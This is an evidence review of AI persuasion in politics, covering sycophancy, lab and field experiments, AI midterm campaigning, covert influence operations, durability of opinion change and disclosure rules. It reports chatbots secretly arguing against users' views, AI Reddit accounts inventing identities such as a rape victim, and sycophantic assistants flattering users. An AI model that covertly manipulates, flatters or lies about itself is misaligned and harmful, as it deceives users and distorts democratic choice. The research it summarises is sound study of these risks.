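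Commercial incentives probably work best against errors that customers can catch. An assistant that gives wrong doses of blood-pressure medicine will soon cost its owner money, but describing the evidence on rent caps a little too favourably may never do so, because few users could tell.

These incentives are weaker still where a government decides what a model may tell people. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade*, a political science preprint, predicts that state control over AI development will build a regime's preferred narratives into the technology, and counts this among the main political risks of AI. The effect can be selective. DeepSeek was as moderate as its American rivals on the political questions that Burn-Murdoch chose, but its own app avoids discussing the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre.

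### Following the evidence or the user

Sycophancy is a different problem for the argument, because a chatbot that agrees with everyone doesn't move them towards a common position. Rosen-Birch accuses Burn-Murdoch of ignoring this. From Arse to Elbow suspects that sycophancy is why even the simulated users stayed so divided after their conversations.

Matthews admits that sycophancy is the main reason to doubt his prediction. He thinks that chatbots support outright delusions only for a minority of users, after very long conversations, and that companies are under pressure to fix the problem because they may have to pay large sums to people who are harmed. Williams accepts that sycophancy and personalisation introduce "genuine biases", but expects chatbots to remain much more reliable than the alternatives.

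The experiments on sycophancy support this reply better for questions of fact than for personal quarrels, where there is no expert consensus to follow. Williams's argument is therefore most convincing for factual questions, such as whether vaccines cause autism.

Because that argument compares chatbots with other sources, the most relevant experiments give some people a chatbot and others the source they would otherwise have used. Lennart Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute did this in 2025 with nearly 2,900 people, who researched political issues by either talking to an AI or searching the internet. Both groups came to believe more true claims and fewer false ones, by about the same amount. So if chatbots mostly replace search engines, they may have little or no effect on political knowledge. Williams and Matthews expect the gain to come from people who would otherwise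 have relied on social media. Testing this would require an experiment lasting months, since few people go to social media with a particular question in mind.

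## The view that persuasion in experiments will not carry over to daily life

Most of the evidence for the other four views comes from people who agreed to talk to an AI, usually for pay. Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, calls changing such a person's mind the "easy" part. In daily life, it is difficult to get people's attention and even harder to change a view they already hold. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, calls the experiments "easy-mode persuasion" because participants volunteer for long conversations full of facts and trust the chatbot by default. Tadepalli also suspects that people who sign up don't hold their beliefs very strongly.

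Suppose the tenants' campaign has a chatbot as persuasive as the best ones in the experiments. To win over a man watching football, it has to get him to open a text from an unknown number, decide that it isn't a scam and read past the first line. Then he has to keep his new opinion after he sees the landlords' leaflet and talks to his brother-in-law, who owns two flats. An experiment skips these obstacles because it starts with people who are already reading and ends before they hear from the other side.

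### Getting people to start talking

In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) tried to recruit people through advertisements on Meta's platforms, offering $1 for a conversation with a chatbot. Of the 8,253 people who saw the offer, 102 wrote at least one message and 73 (less than 1%) wrote at least two. Judging by the transcripts, people from the paid survey panel also seemed more persuadable, or more willing to engage, than people who came through Meta.

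The researchers then asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how much of a video advertisement's effect in a survey experiment would survive on YouTube, where viewers can look away. The median guess was 14%, and the guesses ranged from 1% to 60%. The finding that a chatbot costs $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning, assumes that advertisements keep only 1% of their experimental effect and chatbots keep all of theirs. If both kept 14%, persuading a voter would cost about $7 by advertisement and between $340 and $530 by chatbot. Someone who chooses to chat is probably paying more attention than someone waiting for a video to start, so chatbots may well keep more than 14%. But nobody has measured either percentage, and which method costs less depends on both.

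Chatbots have become more persuasive since then. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven newer models on 19,145 people and found them more persuasive than campaign advertisements. The group's earlier experiments had found the two roughly equal. Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least. These results apply only to people who are already talking to a chatbot.

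### Eight weeks with a hidden advocate

An AI that people use every day can get their attention without advertising. The best test of whether it could persuade them is a field experiment from November 2026. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One used a custom chatbot that secretly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. Another used an ordinary chatbot. The third used an ordinary chatbot and then had a single conversation in which an AI openly tried to persuade them.

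| Treatment | Change in attitude | Change on a yes-or-no question about the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of stealth persuasion | 0.034 SD | 1 percentage point |
| One overt conversation | 0.36 SD | 21 percentage points |

The overt conversation had about ten times the effect of eight weeks of stealth persuasion, so the stealth effect was not small simply because these people or this policy were unusually hard to move. If the three groups were about the same size, the margin of error on the stealth effect would be roughly 0.09 SD before any statistical adjustment. The true stealth effect could then be zero, or as large as about 0.12 SD, a third of the overt effect.

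Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into an overtly persuasive conversation. This seems right for a campaign that has to wait for its subject to come up. The implications for stealth persuasion in general are less clear, because the small average could have two causes. If one person in ten raised the policy, and the chatbot moved each of them by 0.34 SD, the average would be 0.034 SD. If everyone raised it, the chatbot's hidden arguments must have been very weak.

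The first explanation may be at least partly right. When Jakesch and colleagues had people write about social media with a secretly slanted assistant, opinions moved by 0.22 SD in one sitting. Those writers had to think about the subject because it was their assignment, whereas someone who uses a chatbot for recipes and spreadsheets may go eight weeks without mentioning economic policy.

An operator could get round this by having the assistant raise the subject itself. In Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, the psychologist Jacob Teeny imagines a user asking about dinner and being told that a dish is Kamala Harris's favourite. That would create more chances to persuade users, though each attempt would be weaker and users might notice the pattern. An operator could also try to persuade users on many subjects at once, or do so only in the week before an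 election, when more people ask about politics.

The experiment has little bearing on sycophancy, because the stealth chatbot argued against people's opinions, while a sycophantic one supports them. It also covered only one policy for eight weeks, while some people will use assistants on every subject for decades. A comparison with an ordinary chatbot would not reveal whether using ordinary assistants gradually makes people's errors more alike, because both groups would have been exposed to that effect.

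Other evidence does suggest that ordinary answers move political opinions very little. In experiments reported in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025), a model was persuasive when explicitly instructed to argue for one side. When the same kind of conversation was merely informative, it had no detectable effect, and the estimate was precise enough to rule out the smallest effect the researchers had decided beforehand would matter. A single conversation therefore didn't pass on to users any slant the model had by default.

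### Advertisements and text messages in the midterms

American campaigns used AI far more in the 2026 midterm elections than ever before. The Wesleyan Media Project's *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026) reports at least 164 advertisements made or enhanced with AI by 4 September. *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) puts the final spending total higher, at over 3,000 times that of the 2024 cycle, and reports that 90% of the advertisements came from Republican-affiliated groups. Tadepalli notes that the Republicans lost badly and that the campaigns themselves acknowledged the advertisements weren't very effective.

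This is weak evidence about the kind of persuasion that worked in experiments. Most of the effect there came from conversations in which an AI supplied facts and answered objections, which a video can't do. Some of the advertisements used AI only to replace stock footage. Others were deepfakes, and Rogelberg (2026), in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*, reports that over 70% of AI campaign videos carried no disclosure. The $187 million is what campaigns paid to show these advertisements to voters. If the advertisements failed, the most likely reason is that political advertising usually has small effects, whether or not it is made with AI.

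Text messages are a closer test of persuasion in daily life. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes chatbots that campaigns give approved material and instructions for engaging voters. The chatbots can hold thousands of conversations a day, record what voters care about and sometimes try to change their minds. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running in heavily Republican West Virginia, used the technology. He was "personally pretty against AI" but thought the texts could help voters feel listened to.

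Tadepalli cites one campaign in which only 1.7% of targeted voters replied, and 10% to 20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more. For every 100,000 voters, that means 1,700 replies and between 170 and 340 long conversations. The average conversation in the British experiments lasted only nine minutes, so the number of voters who talked for at least that long must fall between the number of hour-long conversations and the 1,700 replies. It would also help to know how many people reply when a human volunteer sends the text. If the response rate is similar, AI still lets a campaign reach many more people for the same money.

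Voters may also resent being contacted. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) asked people in the United States and Britain to imagine that a campaigner or a campaign's chatbot had contacted them about an issue, sometimes with the aim of changing their minds. It reports that people reacted more negatively to attempts at persuasion and to the use of AI. Reactions to an imagined contact are weak evidence of how people would really behave, but they are consistent with the low response rate.

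### What the polls can and can't show

Tadepalli considers the election results the most compelling evidence. If AI messages had changed many minds, there should have been a late swing towards Republicans, who sent most of them, and polls would have missed part of it. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

The inference is weak, mainly because polls can be wrong for many other reasons. Pollsters may reach too few of one party's supporters or misjudge who will vote, and most undecided voters may choose the same side for reasons unrelated to campaigning. In 2020, before campaigns had chatbots like these, American polls overstated Joe Biden's lead by about four points. If AI advertisements moved the 2026 result half a point towards the Republicans, then without them the polls would have underestimated Democrats by 4.5 points instead of 4, and nobody could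 have detected that effect from the polling error.

The timing of the spending also weakens the argument, because at least $80 million of it had happened by early September. Any voters it persuaded would have given pollsters their new preference in October, so the polls would have included the change and the polling error would not reveal it. The argument therefore works only against a large, late effect. That still counts against the most dramatic fears, since an AI that could shift an electorate by ten points in the final week would probably have caused a noticeable error. A campaign could learn much more by choosing at random which voters to text and then comparing turnout and opinions between those it texted and those it didn't.

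### Covert influence operations

OpenAI's first report on covert propaganda operations that used its models, in May 2024, described five, which Tadepalli calls "hilariously" ineffective. OpenAI rated each on the six-level Breakout Scale, where level 1 means that the posts stay within one community on one platform and level 6 means that they provoke a government response or violence. None rose above level 2. Many operators had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. These failures are relevant because governments that run covert propaganda have money and few scruples, and so might be expected to be the first to benefit from persuasive AI.

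Those operations used models that are now old. Later reports describe more elaborate work but still no great success. In 2025 Anthropic reported that a commercial operation had used Claude to run more than 100 fake political personas for several clients. The personas interacted with tens of thousands of real accounts. None of their posts went viral, but the operators seemed to want long-lasting accounts that regularly expressed moderate opinions. Such an operation would score low on the Breakout Scale even if it were doing what its clients had paid for, because the scale measures how far posts spread, not how many readers they convince.

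*What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026), an overview by the UK AI Security Institute, lists more recent examples. Extremist groups have used AI to scale up recruitment, and influence operations have used it to produce content quickly in many languages. The overview cautions that such examples don't show how effective the influence is.

Company reports also cover only the operations that companies catch. A government that runs an open model on its own computers won't appear in OpenAI's records, and a clumsy operation is easier to find than a careful one. The same problem affects Tadepalli's informal evidence. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, found hundreds of fake accounts arguing that Nvidia should be free to sell chips to China, and Tadepalli doubts that any of them changed anyone's mind. Tadepalli is probably right about accounts with no followers and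 an obvious AI style, but readers persuaded by a convincing fake account would remember it as a person.

### The University of Zurich's experiment on Reddit

Over several months from late 2024, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written comments from anonymous accounts on the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView. People there post an opinion, invite others to argue them out of it, and award a "delta" to any comment that succeeds. According to Linch, who discusses the experiment in Forethought's review, the AI, GPT-4o, changed people's minds at a rate that put it in the 98th percentile of the forum's users.

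In an earlier OpenAI test, contractors rated GPT-4o's written arguments at about the 78th percentile of comparable human ones. Linch takes the gap as a sign that laboratory tests may not show everything a model can do. But the two figures measure different things, since a contractor can rate an argument highly without being persuaded by it. The AI accounts on Reddit were also free to lie, and in different comments they pretended to be a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter.

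None of the people who read these comments had agreed to take part, and the forum's rules banned undisclosed AI comments. Some were discussing painful subjects and received sympathy or disagreement from someone who didn't exist. After the forum's moderators complained, the university's ethics commission gave the lead researcher a formal warning. The moderators then made the experiment public, and the researchers later decided not to publish, so other researchers can't check the results against a full paper and its data.

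Linch agrees that the experiment was unethical but argues that this made it more realistic, because people who use AI to manipulate others will also lie and conceal what they are doing. The point is uncomfortable but reasonable, since experimenters who follow the rules have to leave out some of the methods a swindler would try first. But nobody can tell how much of the AI's success came from its arguments and how much from the life stories it made up.

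The experiment answers part of the objection to laboratory studies. Nobody paid the readers, they thought they were talking to people, and each AI comment competed with human comments under the same post. But the AI didn't have to win their attention, because people post on r/ChangeMyView to hear the other side and read the replies for that reason. The result suggests that AI persuasion can survive competition outside the laboratory once someone is willing to listen. It is little evidence of how AI would affect people who aren't looking for other views, such as the man watching football.

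### When people ask first

Many people put themselves in the same position as those Reddit users by asking a chatbot about politics. In the Pew survey before the midterms, 8% of American adults were using chatbots for election information. 虎嗅网's *AI的说服靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a Chinese commentary on a news feature in *Science*, describes the poor response to the Yale team's Meta advertisements but counters that many people already talk to AI of their own accord.

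The commentary also mentions an experiment in which an AI quietly recommended one of two books, and 68% of people chose it. If the books were equally attractive, half would have chosen it without the recommendation. People seldom have a settled opinion about two unfamiliar books, and nobody campaigns for the other one. A recommendation can therefore determine their choice, as it might for a voter choosing between two unknown school board candidates. Most people probably have firmer views on a familiar economic policy.

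Kalla's experiment limits this argument. Its participants also started their own conversations, and stealth persuasion still had little effect on their views. A user can pay attention to an assistant without paying attention to the subject its operator cares about. The exceptions are people who ask for help deciding how to vote, about 3% of American adults in the Pew survey. They give the assistant their attention and some of their trust when both matter most, but any effect on them would barely show in an average across all users.

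### Trust and party politics

That trust may not last if chatbots become associated with a party. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) tested this in the experiment with 2,144 Americans mentioned above. ChatGPT tried for three rounds to talk each person out of an economic belief that most economists reject, such as that rent control improves the supply and quality of affordable housing.

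Beforehand, one group saw a blank screen and another read a general warning that AI can be biased. A third read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed. The fourth read this too, with true details connecting Sam Altman to that party and a photograph of him with one of its leading politicians. The researchers could find such details and photographs for both parties because Altman had donated to Joe Biden's re-election and to Donald Trump's inauguration.

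Agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a 0-to-4 scale among people who saw no warning. It fell by 0.93 points after the shorter partisan warning and 0.86 after the longer one, a 28% smaller drop than with no warning (95% confidence interval 16% to 40%). Without a warning, 34.4% of people completely reversed their opinion, compared with 22.1% after the longer partisan warning. The general warning that the AI was fallible made no detectable difference, so people seem to have reacted to the idea that it was on the other side.

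The transcripts help to explain the result. People who saw the longer warning wrote more and argued more with the AI. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which an AI wrote every reply, but some participants believed they were talking to a person. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less and were more persuaded. Many people think an AI can't really hold an opinion or change it, so they see no point in arguing with it. A partisan label may reduce the AI's persuasive advantage, or remove it, by making the AI seem like an opponent worth arguing with.

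DiGiuseppe and Robison infer that earlier experiments may overstate how persuasive AI will be once politicians routinely attack it. Trump has already called AI "woke", and Republicans who saw no warning were more likely than Democrats to think ChatGPT was biased against them. But nearly three-quarters of the persuasive effect remained after the study's strongest warning. The study tested one short conversation, immediately after people had read the warning. Years of hearing that a chatbot belongs to the other party might weaken the effect further. People might also switch to a chatbot they associate with their own side and trust it more than they ever trusted a neutral one.

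### Weighing the two kinds of evidence

Linch tries to estimate how persuasive AI is by combining laboratory results with evidence from the outside world. The scale runs from an average person, through an average professional on the job, to the best human persuaders and beyond. The experiments alone would put AI at or above the professional level. But with a few exceptions, the visible effects in the world seem much smaller than that would imply, and Linch gives this real-world evidence more weight. Linch's best guess, held with moderate uncertainty, is that AI's persuasive ability, broadly defined, falls somewhere between that of an average person and that of an average professional.

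This estimate depends partly on how persuasion is defined. Linch includes winning attention and building relationships, so a persuader who can't get anyone to listen counts as a poor one. If persuasion means only changing the mind of someone who is already listening, low response rates to campaign texts are not evidence against AI's ability. The broad definition is more useful for judging a campaign's chances. The narrow one is more relevant to an assistant with hundreds of millions of regular users, because they are already listening to it.

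Visible effects can also be small because few people have tried to use AI for persuasion. Campaigns adopt new methods slowly, and the models that outperformed the elite debaters were new in 2026. In the *Science* feature, as 虎嗅网 recounts it, the social scientist Robb Willer doubts that better models will transform persuasion, arguing that people have studied it for thousands of years and are probably closer to the upper limit of persuasiveness than to the lower. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan adds that people have had similar fears about every new communication technology, and that these have mostly proved exaggerated. This is a good reason to start sceptical, but earlier media couldn't answer each listener's objections.

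*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that conversations with an AI raised the share of participants who signed real petitions by 19.7 percentage points. This weakens another common objection, that people in experiments only move a slider. The paper also found no correlation between the AI's effects on attitudes and its effects on behaviour, so an AI might get some people to act while barely changing what they think, or change their opinions without getting them to act. This also complicates the sceptics' case, because Kalla's field experiment measured attitudes.

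The laboratory and field results are compatible if AI is very persuasive in conversations about a subject but such conversations are rare. Kalla's design could test this by adding a group whose chatbot is allowed to bring up the policy itself. If opinions in that group moved much further, the main obstacle to persuasion would be that the subject rarely comes up, which an operator could change. If they hardly moved, people would seem to resist persuasion they hadn't asked for, even from an assistant they use every day.

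## Whether changed beliefs last, build up and add up across a population

If an AI changes a voter's mind but she changes it back before she votes, the election result is the same. Most persuasion experiments end minutes after the conversation, so they can't show how often this happens. A few research teams have followed up with their participants. Lin and colleagues waited more than a month after their American election experiment, and Hackenburg and colleagues waited a month after the first of their British experiments. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, waited two months. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, waited about two weeks to see whether a chatbot had changed how wrong people thought certain acts were.

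| Study | What people rated | Delay | Did not return | Share of the effect left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | Harris against Trump, 0–100 | Over a month | 16% | 34%, or 25% if everyone who dropped out had changed back |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, conversation | A policy, 0–100 | One month | Left out of the estimate | 36% and 42%, in two sets of conversations |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 200-word message | A policy, 0–100 | One month | Left out of the estimate | 50% |
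| Costello and colleagues | A conspiracy theory they believed | Two months | — | About all |
| Teng and colleagues | How immoral an act was, 1–9 | 14–16 days | 11% | About all |

### How solid the one-third figure is

In the American experiment, Lin and colleagues estimated that about a third of the initial shift survived a month later. They compared how far each person had moved straight after the conversation with how far she was from her starting point at follow-up. On average, each point of immediate movement went with 0.34 points a month later. This figure is less secure than it looks because it does not come from comparing the two groups at follow-up. *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary in *Nature*, treats the surviving third as an answer to critics who assume that such shifts are volatile and don't matter.

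With this method, a slip can look like persuasion. Suppose a voter whose real preference is 60 clicks 50 by accident before the conversation, then answers 60 right after it and again a month later. The AI didn't change her view, but her answers look like a lasting 10-point shift. The researchers tested the method on simulated data, but their simulated voters never made this kind of slip in their first two answers.

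Comparing the groups directly avoids the problem and gives a surviving share of 26%, but this estimate is so uncertain that the true figure could be zero. The comparison is also a weak test, because it detected a lasting effect only 41% of the time in the same simulations. A quarter to a third is a reasonable but imprecise guess for candidates.

The British estimates are firmer, since they come from a larger experiment and compare groups directly. Straight after the experiment, a conversation with GPT-4o had moved opinion almost 3 points further than a short written message. A month later, the conversation's effect was 3.2 points and the message's was 3.0, though these estimates are imprecise enough that the conversation could still have been a point or more ahead. If the result holds up, much of the conversation's extra effect fades within weeks, and a campaign trying to influence an election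 a month away might do nearly as well with a short written message.

### Moral judgements after two weeks

Teng and colleagues recruited 53 young people through the University of Hong Kong. The participants rated how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. Each participant then discussed four of the scenarios with a chatbot instructed to change their ratings, and four with a chatbot that kept to non-moral subjects. The persuasive chatbot argued for leniency if the participant had rated the act above 5, the middle of the scale, and for severity if they had rated it below 5.

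The chatbot's effect on ratings of acts that people had judged harshly was still present two weeks later but had not grown, although the paper's abstract describes it as growing. Ratings of these acts fell from 7.48 to 6.98 after the conversation and to 6.81 two weeks later. The second drop was not statistically significant, and ratings of the control scenarios fell by the same 0.17 points over those two weeks. Measured against the control scenarios, the effect was 0.47 points both times, equivalent to about 6 points on a 0–100 scale.

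The chatbot always pushed people towards the middle of the scale, where extreme answers tend to drift anyway when people answer a question twice. The researchers report checks that rule out this drift as the explanation, but a chatbot that pushed some people towards the extremes would be a more convincing test. The change also had limited consequences, because the overall effect on how severely people wanted to punish the wrongdoer had disappeared at follow-up.

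### Why some changes last longer

According to Nieman Lab, the reduction in conspiracy beliefs "persisted undiminished for at least 2 months", while more than half of the change in opinions on candidates and policies disappeared within one month. One likely reason is that support for a candidate depends on many things, and a campaign adds new ones every day. A Trump supporter who warms to Harris after a conversation goes back to friends, news and advertisements that favour Trump. A belief about 9/11, however, may depend on one or two claims. Once someone has learned that steel weakens long before it melts, she is unlikely to stop believing it, and what she later reads about steel will confirm it.

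The moral judgements lasted too, at least for two weeks, so they don't fit a simple contrast between facts and attitudes. Perhaps it matters more whether anyone keeps arguing the other side, which nobody does in the case of the imaginary manager and his relative. If so, a chatbot's effect on an obscure local question could last longer than its effect on a presidential race. The studies differ in too many other ways to settle this, including conversation length and how closely the AI answered each person's own reasons.

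The conspiracy study also moved people towards the truth, so it gives no direct evidence on how long a false belief planted by an AI would last. In the later experiments where an AI promoted conspiracy theories, the researchers had to correct participants straight away, so they couldn't follow the false beliefs over time.

A single follow-up can't show whether an effect will keep fading or level off. If 36% of the effect remains after one month and it keeps shrinking by the same proportion each month, 13% remains after two months and almost nothing after six. If about a third of people changed their minds for good and the rest forgot, 36% could remain years later. Researchers need at least two follow-ups on the same people to distinguish these cases.

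### Whether repetition builds up an effect

People who use an assistant every day may have another conversation before the effect of the last one has faded. Suppose one conversation a month moves someone 9 points, and 40% of the accumulated effect remains after each month. She would be 9 points from her starting position after the first conversation and 12.6 after the second. The total would approach 9/(1 − 0.4), or 15 points, so repetition would add at most two-thirds to the effect of a single conversation. The real total could be lower, because arguments she has already heard may move her less, or higher, if she comes to trust the assistant more.

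Kalla's eight weeks of stealth persuasion barely moved political opinion. The other longer experiments mostly concern personal advice and companionship. In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic assistant, a neutral one, a challenging one or none. Those with an assistant had 12 conversations with it over three weeks. The researchers chose topics on which uncritical support could do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

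People felt more and more understood by the sycophantic assistant, although it kept no memory of earlier conversations. Their willingness to ask it for advice, compared with asking friends and family, rose early and then stayed about the same. The gap between their willingness to ask the assistant and their willingness to ask friends and family was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale than among people with the neutral assistant. Their certainty about their own views stayed flat or fell slightly and was no higher than in the neutral group, and they became no less humble about their opinions.

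The last two results count against the idea that flattery makes people steadily surer of themselves, at least over three weeks and on personal matters. But people's feelings about others did change. Those with the sycophantic assistant rated their satisfaction with their social lives at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group, though they spent just as much time with others. Ibrahim and colleagues think the assistant raised the standard of comparison. People in the neutral group felt more understood by other people than by the AI, by 0.56 points, compared with only 0.13 in the sycophantic group. In a separate experiment, people who had just talked to a sycophantic AI expected it to take more effort to make a friend or relative understand the same problem.

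These differences are small and depend on the comparison. A second AI removed any validating language from the neutral assistant's replies, so that assistant was probably more neutral than the ones most people use. The group without an assistant filled in only the first and last surveys, so the weekly results can't show whether a sycophantic assistant leaves people less satisfied than having no assistant.

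The researchers also let 500 other people try all three kinds of assistant without labels and pick one to continue with. Of these, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best, but were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants, who were deciding about investments and puzzles, had liked extra sycophancy less, so people may want agreement mainly when the subject is themselves.

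An earlier trial leaves more doubt about cause and effect. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. Those who used it more ended up lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less social, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels. But people chose how long to talk, so growing loneliness may have led to heavier use. Average loneliness and time with other people both fell slightly over the month, but the trial had no group without a chatbot for comparison, and the researchers note that holidays or the season could explain both changes.

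The trial randomly assigned people to text or voice and to different topics. Tamai and Dan (2026), in *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom*, summarise it as finding no significant effect of these conditions. The original version of the trial paper reported slightly better outcomes for voice, but only after adjusting for time spent. Since voice also led people to talk for longer, that adjustment could itself create a difference. Average daily use hardly changed from week to week, which gives no sign of escalating use, though everyone was told to keep using the chatbot.

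### A rough calculation for a whole population

Individual effects translate into a change in average opinion roughly as follows:

net change ≈ (share reached × average effect × share that persists) − (what opposing persuaders achieve)

The same multiplication gives the opponents' total. The result depends heavily on the share of people reached. If 1.7% of voters reply to a campaign's text messages, as in the campaign Tadepalli cites, and a chatbot moves each person who replies by 10 points, a third of which lasts, average opinion changes by 0.017 × 10 × 1/3, or about 0.06 points on a 0–100 scale. If half of all adults use an assistant that moves each user by a lasting 1 point, the average changes by 0.5 points.

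| Input | Campaign texts | Popular assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Share reached | 1.7%: measured, in one campaign | 50%: assumed, though 44% of US adults told Pew they use ChatGPT |
| Average effect | 10 points: measured in paid experiments, assumed for texts | 1 point: assumed |
| Share that persists | One third: measured for candidates in a paid experiment, assumed for texts | Already included in the 1 point |
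| Opposing persuaders | None: assumed | None: assumed |
| Net change | 0.06 points | 0.5 points |

The assistant's lasting effect on each person is less than a third of the texts' effect, but it reaches about 30 times as many people, so its total effect is almost nine times as large. The figure for texts is probably too high, because people who reply don't necessarily go on to have a conversation. If only the 10% to 20% of people who replied and stayed for an hour or more were persuaded, the change would be about 0.01 points.

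The least well-supported number in the table is the assistant's 1 point. Kalla's estimate for stealth persuasion comes to a little under 1 point if ratings have a standard deviation of 25, and that chatbot was trying to change people's minds. A lasting effect of 1 point therefore seems possible for an assistant whose owner deliberately slants it, but high for one that only has a default leaning. The calculation also leaves out the effect of people passing their new opinions on to others, which would raise both totals.

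### Why campaigns cancel out and a shared slant doesn't

If the tenants' campaign and the landlords' campaign each text the same number of voters with equally persuasive chatbots, the two halves of the formula are equal and the average doesn't change, though individuals may have changed their minds in both directions. If the landlords can afford to text twice as many people, they gain 0.06 points overall.

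If a popular assistant favours rent caps, landlords have no equivalent way to counter it. They can run their own chatbot, but they can't put it into the conversations people are already having with the assistant. Rival assistants that leaned the other way would help offset the slant, but most of those in Burn-Murdoch's simulation leaned the same way.

The same logic applies when nobody intends a slant. Suppose people get their information from 100 unrelated sources with equal audiences, each leaning about 1 point in a random direction. The slants mostly cancel, and the average slant is typically about 0.1 points (1/√100). If everybody uses one source, the average slant is about 1 point.

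This calculation misses the effect of sycophancy, which can push supporters and opponents apart without moving the average. If two groups of equal size go from 60 and 40 to 65 and 35, the formula gives zero, but the gap between them has grown by half, which could make a compromise much harder to reach. The gap could also shrink, as it did with the ordinary chatbot in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment.

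### When half a point would matter

How much a half-point shift in ratings changes a vote depends on how many people are near the middle. If ratings follow a bell curve around 50 with an SD of 25, moving everyone up by half a point takes about 0.8% of people from just below 50 to just above it. Support rises from 50% to 50.8%, and the lead grows by 1.6 percentage points. Donald Trump won Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin in 2016 by less than 1 percentage point each. But most voters in a presidential election are far from the middle, so the same shift would change fewer votes.

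AI persuasion is more likely to matter in votes on ballot measures, as is true of older kinds of campaigning. *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters* (Petrova, 2025) describes a test on a Massachusetts proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs, in which support among sceptics rose by nearly 15 points after one conversation with an AI. That was an immediate effect in a paid experiment, but it is about four times the effect the same researchers found among likely Trump voters.

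A small change in the average can also come from a large change in a few people. Average confidence in a vaccine falls by half a point on a 100-point scale if everyone becomes slightly less sure, which would probably have no consequences. It falls just as much if one adult in 200 goes from complete confidence to none. In the United States that would be more than a million people, which could matter for measles, because stopping its spread requires about 95% of a community to be immune.

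## Whether disclosure, training and law can limit the influence

Most safeguards target deliberate persuasion, because a label can disclose a plan to change opinions and a law can forbid it. Flattery by an assistant is harder to address this way because it can happen without anyone intending it. Errors that spread because most people use the same few assistants are even harder to address, since each answer may look harmless by itself.

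### Telling people what a chatbot is trying to do

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required companies to make sure people know when they are talking to an AI. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested whether such disclosure makes a chatbot less persuasive. In the week before the rule took effect, 1,500 British adults each discussed one of 60 policies with a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra. The researchers chose policies on which AI had been especially persuasive in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. They told the chatbot to use facts and evidence and to hide its persuasive goal.

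A third of the participants saw no label. Another third saw a card with the EU's "AI generated" badge before the chat and a banner during it. The rest saw the same badge and a warning that the chatbot had instructions to change their opinion. Their card also stated the position the chatbot would argue for and quoted its instructions, including the order to hide its goal.

| What people saw | Average rise in support (0–100 scale) |
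|---|---|
| No label | 12.6 points |
| AI label | 13.1 points |
| AI label and persuasive purpose | 6.3 points |

The AI label made no meaningful difference, and the researchers could rule out an effect larger than 3.7 points in either direction. Nearly everyone noticed the label, but at least 98% of people in every group knew they were talking to an AI, so it added little to what they knew. Isabel Gallegos and colleagues had also found that labelling written messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. A label might have more effect on a forum such as r/ChangeMyView, where readers mistook AI accounts for people.

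Telling people the chatbot's purpose halved the shift in their ratings, from 12.6 points to 6.3. People who knew the purpose silently argued back more and found the conversation more manipulative, but were barely angrier. The chatbot's effect may have fallen by more than half, because the experiment had no comparison group that discussed a neutral subject to show how much ratings would have risen anyway. If they would have risen by 2 points, the effect fell from 10.6 points to 4.3, or by about 60%.

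The result might be different in a real campaign. The card revealed that the chatbot had been ordered to hide something, and an open campaign would have no such order to reveal. People might also get used to the warning and stop reading it. On the other hand, participants had to exchange at least two messages with the chatbot, whereas a voter who reads the warning can close the chat.

Disclosing the sponsor works against open persuasion, and against covert persuasion if someone can force the operator to be honest. Sponsors who pay for covert persuasion won't reveal themselves voluntarily, so Rauchfleisch and Jungherr want disclosures to be binding and open to audit. An ordinary flattering assistant has no sponsor to disclose. Its maker could tell users that training rewards answers people like, but nobody has tested whether that would help.

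### Warning people about chatbots in general

A school or an election authority can give a general warning, so it doesn't depend on the operator's honesty. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) warned some participants that language models can have motives beyond giving accurate information, that people can prompt them to persuade or manipulate, and that the models may present only one side.

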